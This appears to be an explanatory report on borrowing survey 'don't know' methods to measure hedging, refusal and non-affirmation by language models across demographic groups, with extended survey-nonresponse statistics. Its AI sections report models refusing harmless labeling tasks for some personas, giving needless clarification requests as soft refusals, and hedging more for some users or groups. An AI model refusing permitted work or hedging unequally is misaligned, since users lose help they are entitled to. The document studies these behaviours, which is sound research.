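# Survey "don't know" methods as a model for measuring hedging and non-affirmation in language model answers across demographic groups

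## What counts as a non-answer, from a person or from a language model?

Survey nonresponse occurs when a researcher tries to collect information from a person and doesn't get it. Some people in a sample never take part. Others take part but say they don't know the answer to a particular question, decline to answer it or leave it blank. Survey researchers have studied these gaps for decades because people who give no answer often differ from people who do, and because a comparison between two groups can mislead when one answers less often.

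Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also give what look like non-answers. Asked a yes-or-no question, a model may refuse, describe both sides, or say yes and then partly take it back in the next sentence. Researchers now count such responses and compare the counts across nationalities, ages, genders and religions. Researchers could borrow survey methods for this work because of the similarity, but those methods assume a particular kind of non-answer, and language models also produce others.

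### Non-answers in a survey

Unit nonresponse occurs when a survey gets no data from a sampled person or household, for example because nobody was home or someone refused to take part. Item nonresponse occurs when someone takes part in the survey but does not give a substantive answer to a question. A substantive answer takes a position, such as yes, no, support or oppose.

The line between unit and item nonresponse depends partly on how pollsters classify incomplete interviews. *Standard Definitions* (2023), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), sets out the codes pollsters use to report the outcome of each case. Under one example rule, an interview is complete if the respondent answered more than 80 percent of the questions, partial at 50 to 80 percent, and a "break-off" below 50 percent. AAPOR classes break-offs as a type of refusal, so a respondent who leaves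 enough items unanswered can be counted as having refused the survey.

The word "refusal" also has more than one meaning. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Requirements for Calculating and Reporting Response Rates*, it means that an eligible household or person declined the whole survey. Interviewers also use it when a participant answers forty questions but declines the one about income.

How a survey question records the lack of a position depends on the options the questionnaire offers. The usual option is a "don't know" response, with which respondents state that they have no answer, whatever the reason. Some researchers first ask a filter question ("Do you have an opinion on this?") and ask the real question only of those who say yes. Web surveys may let people skip an item. *Public opinion without opinions* (van de Maat, 2019) classifies all of these as item nonresponse and distinguishes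 them from blanks that a researcher creates on purpose, as when people without a car are not shown questions about parking.

A neutral midpoint, such as "neither agree nor disagree", is recorded as an answer. Some respondents choose it because they have weighed the matter and hold a middle position, while others have no opinion and use it as a hidden "don't know". Both are recorded as the same number. Forced-choice designs remove the midpoint and every other way to avoid choosing, so the data show no missing answers, though van de Maat notes that the effect on data quality is largely unknown.

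A "don't know" is a missing value when researchers want to estimate how opinion divides, but it is the result when they want to find out how many people have no view on a treaty. Researchers who count hedging by language models are usually also trying to measure the non-answer itself.

### Non-answers from a language model

A model does not choose whether to take part, so the closest counterpart to unit nonresponse is a request that returns no text, and the match is weak. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. In 2 percent of cases they received an error showing that a safety filter had blocked the request, which they regard as the barest form of refusal. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, retried failed calls up to three times and excluded those that still failed.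 Their data could therefore omit filter errors that Li, Wang and colleagues would count as refusals.

Nearly everything else a model returns is text, and the researcher has to decide what the text amounts to.

A refusal is a response that declines to answer or to do the task. Li and colleagues judge this by what the response delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task anyway, or the reverse. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, include among refusals responses in which the model writes that it cannot tell whether a text is offensive without more context. An interviewer who heard that from a person would probably record it as "don't know". *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a study of how models treat users who write in a dialect or state who they are, counts even needless requests for clarification as "soft refusals",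 on the grounds that the user goes without the service either way.

Hedging means referring to an opposing view in a way that weakens commitment to an answer. This definition follows *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, in which Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) asked models about the human rights of 205 national and ethnic identities. They count a response as hedging if it gives an opposing view equal weight, mentions one but plays it down, or only hints that one exists. They do not count a response that raises an opposing view to refute it.

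Non-affirmation means that a response contains neither a clear yes nor an equivalent such as "Of course they should." If the researcher reverses the question and asks whether a group should be *denied* a right, a firm no counts as affirmation.

A balanced answer sets out several views and endorses none, which may be what the developer wanted. Anthropic writes in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that its model should try to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. It measures opposing perspectives and refusals separately, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its responses and refused in 5 percent. Javed and colleagues accept that hedging can be desirable on contested questions, but they hold that human rights apply to everyone and that a balanced answer about them is a failure. Researchers who count hedges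 as faults need to explain why a balanced answer to the question is wrong.

### One question, five responses

Suppose that a user asks, "Should people in Northport be allowed to vote in county elections?" The town and the responses are invented.

- A: "Yes. They live in the county and pay its taxes."
- B: "Yes, they should, though some people feel that a town with its own council shouldn't have a say."
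- C: "Supporters point to the taxes Northport pays, opponents to its separate council. Both have a case."
- D: "No. Northport left the county years ago."
- E: "I can't discuss elections."

| | No hedging | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| **Affirms** | A | B |
| **Does not affirm** | D, E | C |

Affirming and hedging are separate dimensions, so there are four combinations. Response B is hard to classify on one dimension alone because it contains a clear yes but also weakens it. A researcher who measured only affirmation would miss the hedge, while one who measured only hedging would group B with C, which never says yes.

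The lower left cell also mixes different kinds of answer. D takes a position and E declines to, but both count as non-affirmation without hedging. A high rate of non-affirmation could come from a model that opposes something or from one that avoids the subject, and only a separate count of refusals would distinguish the two.

If five people gave these same answers in a survey that offers yes, no and "don't know", the interviewer would record both A and B as yes, and B's reservation would be lost unless the interviewer wrote it in the margin. D would be recorded as no. C would most likely become a "don't know" and E a refusal to answer the item. These categories are mutually exclusive, and methods for dealing with item nonresponse rely on this because they treat an answer as either present or missing. B's answer is present but less firm than A's. Survey researchers usually measure firmness,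 if at all, with a further question about how strongly the respondent feels.

The table also depends on how hedging is defined. Studies define it differently, so their published hedging rates may measure very different things. Another possible response is "Yes, although the polling station there is closed this year." Under the definition of Javed and colleagues, this adds practical context and is not a hedge, because it presents no opposing view. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of models that grade other models, uses a hedging rubric (written scoring instructions) that covers opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats, so "although" could well make this response count as hedging. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues count hedging words per 100 words of text. Their examples include "might", "could" and "it depends", none of which appears in this response.

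### Text classifiers and autoraters

Studies of this kind involve thousands of responses, too many to label by hand, so they use text classifiers, programs that take in a text and return a label such as "refusal" or "not refusal". The simplest classifiers search for strings of characters. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it starts with "I'm sorry", "as an AI", "I cannot" or a similar phrase.

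String searches are easy to run and repeat. They can detect refusals well, since refusals tend to be formulaic. In a hand check of the keyword detector in *Dialect vs Demographics*, every response it flagged was a refusal, and it caught 98.5 percent of the refusals in the sample. Affirmation is harder to detect this way. Javed and colleagues include a crude measure that looks for the word "yes" anywhere in the response, which would count "There is no simple yes or no here" as an affirmation and miss "Certainly".

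An autorater, which many researchers call an LLM judge, is a language model used to classify the responses of other models. The researcher writes a rubric and sends it to the autorater with the question and the response, and the autorater returns a label in a fixed format. In the human rights study, the autorater labels whether the answer is yes and whether the response provides multiple perspectives, then picks a letter for the kind of perspective. The sample output in the instructions, "0, 1, A", represents a hedged yes, in which the response affirms the right but offers more than one perspective and gives the opposing one equal weight.

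*Jagged Judges* separates hedging from refusal in another way, using two rubrics. The judge uses one to score hedging from 1 to 5 and the other to assess how far the response complied with the request. The second rubric states that caveats, opposing perspectives and uncertainty don't affect compliance. Response B would therefore get a raised score for hedging but not for refusal.

An autorater can recognize "Certainly" as a yes, but it also makes mistakes, so researchers compare its labels with human ones. Li and colleagues had two team members label 100 responses. The judge model, GPT-5.5, agreed with them on 95 when sorting responses into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance, but only about 81 percent of the time on whether a refusal steered the user toward a morally better course of action. Autoraters label subtler categories, such as hedging, less accurately.

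Agreement between two autoraters is weaker evidence, because they could be consistent and still share a mistake. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise.

### Three roles for a group

A demographic group can be the people who answer or ask a question, the people the question is about, or the people a model is told to impersonate. The same gap in non-answer rates means something different in each role.

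If older survey respondents say "don't know" more often than younger ones, it is unclear what the older ones would have said, or whether they had an opinion at all. With a chatbot, the group receives the non-answer instead of giving it, so there is no missing opinion to recover, and the difference between groups is in the service they get. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues put statements such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before the same 30 requests for career advice. Neither of the two models they tested refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged more toward younger men. When hedging differs in this way, one user is told "You should take the lead" and another is told that they "might consider, if appropriate" doing more.

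A question can be about a group without any of its members taking part. Javed and colleagues asked language models whether people of different identities should have the right to own property, to protest or to return to their country. If a model hedges more for some groups, it endorses the same claim less firmly for them. Whether this is unfair depends on whether every group is owed the same answer, as they are when the question is about a universal right. But the answer about Northport may depend on where the county line runs, so a model could treat two towns differently and be correct about both.

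Researchers ask models to impersonate people in two kinds of project, which have different standards for non-answers. In one, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues assigned models 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability and gave them labeling tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is. The tasks were harmless for every persona, so refusals were errors, and the refusal rate varied with the persona.

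Other researchers use personas as stand-ins for survey participants. In *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, Hou and Wang (2026) call each simulated participant a synthetic respondent and the practice silicon sampling, and they include the treatment of refusals among the choices a study's protocol has to specify. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), evaluations of silicon samples implicitly treat the model as a respondent drawn from the people who match the persona. On that view, the model should be judged against how the human group behaves. Suppose 20 percent of real older respondents and 8 percent of younger ones say "don't know" to some question. A silicon sample with a rate of 8 percent in both groups would show no difference between them but would understate the older group's rate.

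Studies that give models a questionnaire don't always aim for answers that match the human group's. Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Coherence*, had five models fill in a scale of abortion stigma for 627 personas and compared the results with those of a sample of clinic patients. They used the patients' results as a reference point for interpretation, and argued that a supportive health system should avoid reproducing historical levels of stigma.

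A prompt can also identify the user as a member of the group the question is about. If a user writes "I'm from Northport" and then asks whether people in Northport should vote, the model might hedge because of who is asking or because of who the question is about. To find out which, a researcher has to vary the two separately, with outsiders asking about Northport and people from Northport asking about somewhere else.

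## What do people mean when they say "don't know"?

A survey file records a "don't know" as a single code, without the reasoning that a language model usually writes out when it hedges. The person who said it may have no opinion, may have one but not want to make the effort of working it out, may be torn between two sides, or may just be unsure. Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about which of these is most common. This matters when treating a "don't know" as missing data, because doing so assumes that the person had an answer to give.

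### Nonattitudes

The argument began with research on people who did answer. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) drew on a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Converse estimated from roll-call votes that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

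The 1958 answers predicted the 1960 answers no better than the 1956 answers did. If people had gradually changed their minds over the four years, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse instead proposed a "black and white" model, in which part of the public holds a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. The random answers are nonattitudes, survey answers from people who hold no opinion on the matter.

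In this model, if a share *s* of those answering have fixed opinions and the rest flip a fair coin each time, the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this equal to 13 in 20 gives *s* = 0.3, so only three in ten of those answering would have a real opinion.

The model can also be tested. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1958 answers should not help predict their 1960 answers. Converse tested this on a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. The fit was almost perfect, and he concluded that under 20 percent of the electorate held a real opinion on the question. The model fit other questions somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

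On this account, a respondent who says "don't know" is admitting to a nonattitude. The bigger problem would be that many more respondents with nonattitudes give substantive answers anyway, so surveys would record too few "don't knows".

Other researchers blamed the questions. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review written for a National Academy of Sciences panel, presents their argument that a vague question can draw different answers at different times from someone whose opinion hasn't changed. Robert Erikson tested whether people who switched sides were answering at random, in which case their answers should have been unrelated to their other opinions. The average association between opinions, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum), was 0.60 among people who stayed on the same side and 0.29 among those who switched. Erikson took the 0.29 as grounds to reject the model in its literal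 form. Smith thought the drop from 0.60 deserved as much attention, and suspected that there is no sharp line between attitudes and nonattitudes.

Converse argued that bad wording can't be the whole explanation for unstable answers, because the same questions drew much steadier answers from people who cared enough about the subject to raise it themselves elsewhere in the interview. But those people may also be better at working out what a vague question means.

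### Obscure and fictitious issues

A more direct way to test whether people make up opinions is to ask about something they can't have an opinion on. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two extremely obscure bills before Congress, and 26 to 31 percent offered an opinion. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a law that didn't exist, and 33 percent took a side.

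Those figures come from questions without a filter. Other respondents heard a version that ended "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?", and fewer of them gave an opinion. According to Smith, in *Educated Don't Knows*, the correct rate of nonresponse on such items is 100 percent, and the filtered versions came closer to it. Less educated people usually say "don't know" more often than the better educated, but on the unfiltered versions they said it less often. With a filter, the two groups' nonresponse rates differed by less than two percentage points on all three bills.

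How a question is asked also matters a great deal when the issue is real. Schuman and Presser found that an explicit "don't know" option typically raises the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. When the 1978 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7 percent said "don't know" when the question didn't include that option and 22.4 percent when it did.

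In a 2012 experiment, van de Maat gave 5,728 members of a Dutch online panel one of four versions of the same 14 attitude questions. Average item nonresponse was 16 percent when both the question and the list of answers mentioned "don't know", and 14 percent when only the list did. It was 1 percent when people learned only from the introduction that they could skip questions, and zero when they had to choose an answer. A "don't know" rate is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the questionnaire.

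Bishop later returned to the subject with a split-ballot experiment, in which randomly chosen parts of the sample get different versions of a question. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick used three invented issues and repeated the experiment in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (1986). They concluded that people offer opinions on invented issues largely because of pressure to answer, created by the form of the question and by how "don't know" responses are handled.

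But opinions on obscure laws aren't random either. Many people who gave a view on the Monetary Control Act, one of the two bills Schuman and Presser asked about, seem to have supported it because they wanted to control inflation and the act sounded like a way to do that. The act dealt with bank regulation, so their answers reflected a real attitude toward inflation but none toward the bill. This counts against the half of Converse's model in which people answer at random, since people who misread a question the same way each time will give the same answer each time.

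It is also hard to say how much a person must know before an opinion counts as real. Someone who opposes minimum wages on principle can reject an increase without knowing the current rate, and few people would call that a nonattitude. But in a Gallup poll that Smith cites, 96 percent of Americans had an opinion on the importance of a balanced budget, while 25 percent did not know whether the budget was balanced, which seems to be evidence of nonattitudes.

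### Satisficing

Surveys could reduce the pressure to answer by always offering "no opinion", but Jon Krosnick's account of satisficing gives a reason not to. Satisficing means giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out one's own answer. For example, a respondent may need a minute of thought to turn their views on farm subsidies into "somewhat oppose". If the list includes "no opinion", they can choose that without thinking it through, and the survey doesn't record their opinion.

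The two accounts imply different effects of leaving out a no-opinion option. If the option mainly attracts people without opinions, leaving it out should add noise to the data and make answers less consistent over time. If it mainly attracts people who could have answered, leaving it out should not make the data worse.

In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) tested this with nine experiments in three household surveys. They judged answer quality by consistency over time and by response to a deliberate change in the question. Leaving out the no-opinion option did not make answers worse on either measure. The people most likely to choose the option were those with the least education and those who put little effort into reporting their views. People also chose it more often on questions late in the survey and when they answered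 secretly instead of aloud.

Some of these patterns fit satisficing better than others. Toward the end of a questionnaire, people are more likely to be tired than to have fewer opinions. The result for education fits both accounts, because less educated people may also be more likely to have no opinion. The result for secrecy also fits both, because someone who answers in private has less reason to try hard but also less reason to fake an opinion.

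Consistency over time is also a weaker test than it looks. A person who assumes the Monetary Control Act is an anti-inflation law will probably assume so again next month, and will look consistent without ever having had an opinion on the act. Krosnick and colleagues established that answers collected without a "don't know" option were about as good, on their two measures, as answers collected with one. That is a practical reason to leave the option out of some polls, but it doesn't prove that the people who would have chosen it already held opinions. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) have since argued that the option can also change estimates of how much subgroups with different levels of political information disagree.

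### Factual questions

Questions of fact have correct answers, so researchers can check whether people who say "don't know" actually know the answer. If many of them know more than they say, surveys that invite "don't know" answers make the public look more ignorant than it is.

In 2011, Robert Luskin and John Bullock examined what people mean when they say "don't know". According to van de Maat, they offered the response in three ways. One version discouraged it by leaving it off the list and probing for an answer, another listed it and told people to say "don't know" when unsure, and a neutral version did neither. They concluded that people who say they don't know a political fact generally mean it, a finding that became the headline of a blog post, *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011).

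Higher scores without a "don't know" option don't refute this, because lucky guesses would raise scores whether or not any hidden knowledge came to light. If 100 people who would have said "don't know" must choose among four answers and all of them guess, about 25 will be right, and the public will seem better informed although nobody knows anything more. Miller and Orr found in a web survey that estimates of political knowledge were higher when they omitted the option than when they encouraged or discouraged its use. They favor omitting it because scores then no longer depend on who is willing to guess, which may be a fairer way to compare people.

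Some people are more willing to guess than others. *Explaining the Gender Gap in Political Knowledge* (Lizotte and Sidman, 2009) found "don't know" responses from 23 percent of women and 14.8 percent of men across 11 American surveys. The gap in measured knowledge shrank by around 36 percent once the paper's statistical model accounted for men's greater willingness to guess. So "don't know" can also mean "I have an idea, but I'm not sure enough to say it", and people differ in how sure they need to be before they answer.

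### Confidence

Attitude questions have no correct answers, but researchers can ask people how sure they are. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, compared these confidence ratings with "don't know" rates on 161 questions from 11 surveys conducted between 1993 and 2019. The percentage who said "don't know" explained about half the variation in average confidence among the people who answered. The relationship was stronger among similar questions. For one set, about opinions of two recent presidents and ten contenders for the 2020 Democratic nomination, the "don't know" rate explained more than 90 percent of the variation.

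Graham explains the link with a threshold model, in which people say "don't know" when their confidence falls below some level. In an invented example, ten people's confidence on one question, from 0 to 10, is 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9 and 10, and anyone below 3 says "don't know". One person does, and the other nine average 7.2. On a harder question, each person is two points less sure. Two people now say "don't know", and the eight who still answer average only 5.6. Because the harder question lowers everyone's confidence, the number of people who say "don't know" can indicate how sure the others are.

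This fits Smith's suspicion that there is no sharp line between attitudes and nonattitudes better than it fits the view that people either hold fixed opinions or answer at random. A high "don't know" rate is also a useful warning about the substantive answers to the same question. If 20 percent say "don't know", those answers are probably less reliable than the answers to a similar question where 5 percent do. But the finding is about questions and doesn't show what any one respondent meant, and the people in the 20 percent may have had quite different reasons.

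### The "neither/nor" experiment

Other people with no opinion give a hidden "don't know" by choosing the middle answer. "Neither agree nor disagree" suits them especially well because it is true of them.

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2012), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, measured how often this happens by asking people why they had chosen the middle. Their data came from face-to-face interviews with 3,113 people across mainland Britain in April and May 2008. The sample wasn't random, since interviewers filled quotas for age, sex, housing and work, but each respondent was randomly assigned one of three questions:

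- how satisfied or dissatisfied they were with the performance of the European Commission
- how important or unimportant it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology
- whether they agreed that the advantages of genetically modified (GM) foods outweigh any dangers

Each question had five answers printed on a card, with "neither/nor" in the middle. "Don't know" was not on the card, but if someone said it, interviewers recorded it and did not push for another answer.

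Anyone who chose "neither/nor" was then asked what they meant. They could say that they didn't really have an opinion on the issue, that they had an opinion "right in the middle", or neither of these. Those who chose the last option explained their answer in their own words, and coders categorized the explanations. Most of these also meant having no opinion. The table combines both steps.

| | European Commission | Nanotechnology | GM foods |
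|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "neither/nor" | 30% | 12% | 27% |
| Volunteered "don't know" | 29% | 30% | 18% |
| *Of those who chose "neither/nor":* | | | |
| Had no opinion (hidden "don't know") | 79% | 84% | 69% |
| Were neutral | 18% | 13% | 26% |
| Unclear | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| *Of everyone asked:* | | | |
| "Don't know", including hidden | 52% | 40% | 37% |

Before recoding, a large share of people in Britain seemed neutral about the European Commission. Afterwards, only about 5 percent were neutral, and just over half had no opinion.

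Recoding also changed conclusions about who was satisfied with the Commission. Sturgis and colleagues ran the same regression twice, once with all the "neither/nor" answers in the middle of the scale and once with the hidden "don't knows" removed. In the first version, men were significantly more satisfied than women, and people more interested in politics were significantly more satisfied than those less interested. Neither difference was significant in the second version. This is partly because the estimates were less precise, as the number of usable answers fell from 735 to 479. The smaller sample probably explains most of the change for political interest, because its coefficient barely moved, from 0.12 to 0.11. The coefficient for men fell more, from 0.30 to 0.18.

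The team's explanation was that people pick the middle option to avoid the embarrassment of admitting ignorance. If so, those who feel they ought to have a view should do it most. Among people with no opinion on the Commission, 46 percent of those who chose "neither/nor" were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30 percent of those who said "don't know" outright. The pattern was similar for GM foods and interest in science. For nanotechnology, the difference was in the same direction but narrowly missed significance. A simple satisficing account would predict the reverse, with the least interested people choosing the middle because it is easy.

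A simpler explanation was that "don't know" hadn't been on the card, and interested respondents might have been following the rules more carefully. To test this, the team asked a new sample of 2,084 people the Commission and GM questions in October 2008, and put "don't know" on the card for a random half. "Neither/nor" answers hardly fell, from 25 to 24 percent on the Commission and from 28 to 25 percent on GM foods. The researchers found no effect on the number of hidden "don't knows".

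On the Commission question, the option raised "don't know" responses from 24 to 31 percent, and the increase came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. Krosnick would say that these people had opinions but chose "don't know" to avoid the effort of giving them, while Converse would say that they had none and would have picked a side at random without the option. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because nobody asked these people what they meant by "don't know".

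The Pew Research Center saw a similar shift when it let people in the United States and Australia say that they had never heard of a world leader or weren't sure. Fewer people then chose "some confidence" or "not too much confidence", the two moderate answers on a scale with no midpoint, so moderate answers, like neutral ones, can evidently come from people without an opinion.

The British figures of 69 to 84 percent are probably far higher than they would be for, say, taxes or immigration, because the researchers deliberately chose issues that few people think about. The follow-up question could also have encouraged satisficing, since "I don't really have an opinion" was the first answer offered and an easy way to end the discussion. The researchers had no outside measure of people's attitudes to check the recoded answers against, and they acknowledged that calling the original data biased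 rests on an assumption, though a plausible one.

### What stays unknown without a follow-up

A follow-up is just as useful for people who say "don't know" openly, because many of them have opinions. In the 1956 American election study, respondents who didn't take a side could say either that they had no opinion or "not sure, it depends". Smith calculates that across 15 questions, about 60 percent of these responses were "no opinion", 34 percent were "it depends", and the rest were ambiguous. In a national survey on wind energy, interviewers judged that 45 percent of the people who said "don't know" were torn between the options.

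People who are undecided because they feel torn differ from people who have no opinion. On the power and housing question in 1958, 29 percent of the undecided were very interested in politics, compared with 16 percent of those with no opinion, and 23 percent had been to college, compared with 4 percent. Dropping every "don't know" excludes both groups, while moving them all to the midpoint assigns a moderate view to people who have none.

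People also say "I don't know" for reasons that "no opinion" and "it depends" don't cover. They may want to guard their privacy, conceal an unpopular view, or get the interview over with, or they may lack the confidence to speak up or still be thinking. Smith wrote in 1981 that researchers knew virtually nothing about these cases. A follow-up like the British one would identify some of them, such as people who were still thinking. It would be less likely to identify people hiding a view, since they could keep hiding it by saying "I don't really have an opinion."

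## How do unequal "don't know" rates distort comparisons between groups?

The simplest way to handle "don't know" responses is to leave them out and report the opinions of everyone else. This can produce an error, which depends on how many people the researcher leaves out and how far their opinions differ from those of the people who answered. When two groups have different errors, a comparison can show a gap that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

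The arithmetic below leaves nonattitudes aside and covers the simpler case in which everyone has a view and some people don't give it.

### The size of the error

Let *m* be the share of a group that says "don't know", *a* the average answer among those who answered, and *n* the average that the others would have given. On a yes-or-no question, the average is just the share who say yes. The true average for the whole group combines the two parts in proportion to their size:

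true average = (1 − *m*) × *a* + *m* × *n*

A researcher who drops the "don't knows" reports *a*. Subtracting the true average from *a* gives the error:

error = *a* − (1 − *m*) × *a* − *m* × *n* = *m* × (*a* − *n*)

If 20 percent of a group say "don't know" and their support for a policy is 10 points lower than the rest of the group's, the figure reported among those who answer is 2 points too high for the group as a whole. A larger sample doesn't reduce this error, because the share of people who don't answer stays about the same.

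The error in a gap between two groups is the first group's error minus the second's:

*m*₁ × (*a*₁ − *n*₁) − *m*₂ × (*a*₂ − *n*₂)

Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people each include 600 supporters of a policy. In group A, 100 people say "don't know", including 60 supporters. In group B, 300 people say "don't know", including 240 supporters. Among the people who give an answer, support is 60% in A (540 of 900) but about 51% in B (360 of 700).

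| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True support | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| "Don't knows" dropped | 60% | 51.4% | 8.6 points |
| "Don't knows" counted as not supporting | 54% | 36% | 18 points |

The formula gives the same result. In A, people who didn't answer have the same views as those who did, so the error is zero. In B, the error is 0.3 × (51.4 − 80), or about −8.6 points.

Counting "don't knows" as not supporting a policy lowers the support figure whenever a supporter says "don't know", though it can sound harmless in a headline such as "only 36 percent of group B support the policy". Suppose 180 of B's 300 "don't knows" had been supporters, the same 60 percent as in the rest of the group. Dropping the "don't knows" would have given the right answer, 60 percent. Counting them as not supporting would have given 42 percent, against 54 percent in A, and that gap would have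 come entirely from the unequal "don't know" rates.

Dropping the "don't knows" can distort a comparison even when both groups give that answer at the same rate. If 300 people in A had also said "don't know", and 60 percent of them were supporters, dropping the "don't knows" would have produced the same false gap of 8.6 points. It can also hide a real gap. If B had 660 supporters, and 240 of them were among the 300 "don't knows", support would appear to be 60 percent in both groups, although it was really 66 percent in B.

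Unequal "don't know" rates can bias the estimate for the whole public even when the gap between groups is correct. Hansen and Goenaga (2023), in *Gender, Political Resources, and Expressions of Democratic Evaluations*, note that women tend to be more critical than men of how democratic institutions perform, and also say "don't know" more often when asked about this. Suppose a survey samples equal numbers of women and men, that 40 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men are satisfied, and that 30 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men don't answer. If those who don't answer are as satisfied, on average, as those of the same gender who do, the survey will correctly show a 20-point gap. But men are overrepresented among those who answer, so overall satisfaction comes out at 51 percent instead of 50.

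In a real survey, researchers know *m* and *a* but not *n*, so they can see that two groups have different "don't know" rates but can't tell whether the difference has distorted the comparison.

### Who says "don't know" more often

Yildirim and Bulut (2022), in *Income inequality and opinion expression gap in the American public*, combined 596 American surveys from 1960 to 2015 that asked nearly 700,000 respondents to name the most important problem facing the country. About 11 percent said "don't know" or gave no opinion. With other characteristics held constant, the predicted chance of such a response was about 7 percent in the lowest quarter of household incomes and just under 5 percent in the highest.

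By the model's estimates, education made a larger difference than sex or race. The odds of saying "don't know" were about half as high for college graduates as for people who never reached high school. The odds were about 7 percent higher for women than for men and 9 percent lower for white respondents than for everyone else. Older people were less likely than younger people to say "don't know."

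Yildirim and Bulut found a similar gap between rich and poor among high school graduates and among college graduates. The gap was negligible only among people with postgraduate degrees.

The income gap in "don't know" answers seems to be specific to political questions. In *The willingness to state an opinion*, Laurison (2015) analyzed the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies from the 1970s to 2008. In the election studies, half of the lowest income group said "don't know" to at least one political question. In the General Social Survey, people at the top of the income scale gave 13 percent fewer political "don't knows" than people at the bottom, even after Laurison controlled for education, vocabulary test scores, the interviewer's rating of how well they understood the questions, and their "don't knows" on other subjects. Income made no significant difference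 on non-political questions.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain why people answer "don't know" to political questions. In the General Social Survey, only 0.23 percent of respondents said "don't know" when asked whether human nature is fundamentally good or corrupt, while 4.25 percent did when asked how liberal or conservative they were. Laurison concludes that many people with low incomes feel that political opinions are for others to give. He infers this from what his other measures don't explain, since respondents weren't asked why they said "don't know".

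The evidence on race is less consistent. Yildirim and Bulut compared white respondents with all others combined, which could hide differences among the others. When Laurison separated the groups, the difference between Black and white respondents went in opposite directions in the two surveys, and the difference between Latino and white respondents was not significant in either.

Women say "don't know" more often in nearly all of this research, and confidence seems to be part of the reason. Hansen and Goenaga asked 1,093 Americans in an online panel to evaluate six aspects of democracy, and women said "don't know" more often on all six. People's confidence in their own understanding of politics predicted whether they would answer, mainly among women, but their scores on a political knowledge test did not. *Gender and Political Expression among International Relations Scholars and the Public*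 (2025) found the same difference between male and female scholars of international relations, nearly all of whom have doctorates. The female scholars said "don't know" less often than women in the general public, so knowledge matters too, but they were just as unsure of the answers they gave.

These results show who doesn't answer, but little about what those people would have answered. Yildirim and Bulut describe one exception, Adam Berinsky's study of opinion on social welfare policy. Poorer people were less likely to give an opinion, and Berinsky concluded that the polls therefore overstated support for conservative positions. The people missing from the results leaned to one side, as in group B.

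### The gender gap in political knowledge

Researchers often count "don't know" as a wrong answer on tests of political knowledge, which favors people who guess. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women know the answer to a question with four options. The other 40 men all guess, and 10 of them are right. Of the other 40 women, 20 say "don't know" and 20 guess, 5 of them correctly. The men score 70 percent and the women 65 percent, although equal numbers knew the answer.

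Dropping the "don't knows" makes the comparison worse. The men still score 70 percent, but the women now have 65 right answers out of 80, or 81 percent. Everyone dropped was a woman who didn't know the answer, so the women who remain look better informed than women as a whole.

Mondak and Anderson (2004) argued that the gender gap in political knowledge is inflated in real surveys because men are more willing than women to guess. According to Winkler (2024), in *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge*, they attributed a substantial part of the gap to differences in how men and women respond, and *Gender and Political Expression among International Relations Scholars and the Public* reports their finding that half of it disappears once "don't know" responses are eliminated. But they warned that the results "in no way should be construed as offering a complete explanation", as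 quoted by Jerit and Barabas (2016) in *Revisiting the Gender Gap in Political Knowledge*.

Later estimates of the effect, including Lizotte and Sidman's 36 percent, are similar. Winkler used interviews with 950 American high school seniors and modeled each response in two steps, first whether the student attempted an answer and then whether the attempted answer was right. Under the usual scoring, the odds of a correct answer were about 66 percent higher for young men than for young women. In the two-step model, they were about 33 percent higher, which was still a statistically significant difference.

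Winkler also found that students who knew more were more likely to attempt an answer. A "don't know" is therefore some evidence that a student knows less, even though it isn't equivalent to a wrong answer.

*Cross-National Gender Gaps in Political Knowledge* (Fortin-Rittberger, 2016) is the widest comparison, covering 106 post-election surveys in 47 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, men scored 0.11 higher than women when "don't know" counted as wrong. The gap was 0.06 when each person's score was the share of their attempted answers that were correct.

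The 0.06 is stronger evidence of a real gap than it may look, because women were less accurate than men when they did answer, and unequal guessing alone can't produce that result. If men and women knew the same amount and women only guessed less, women should have been more accurate when they answered, as in the invented example, where they scored 81 percent.

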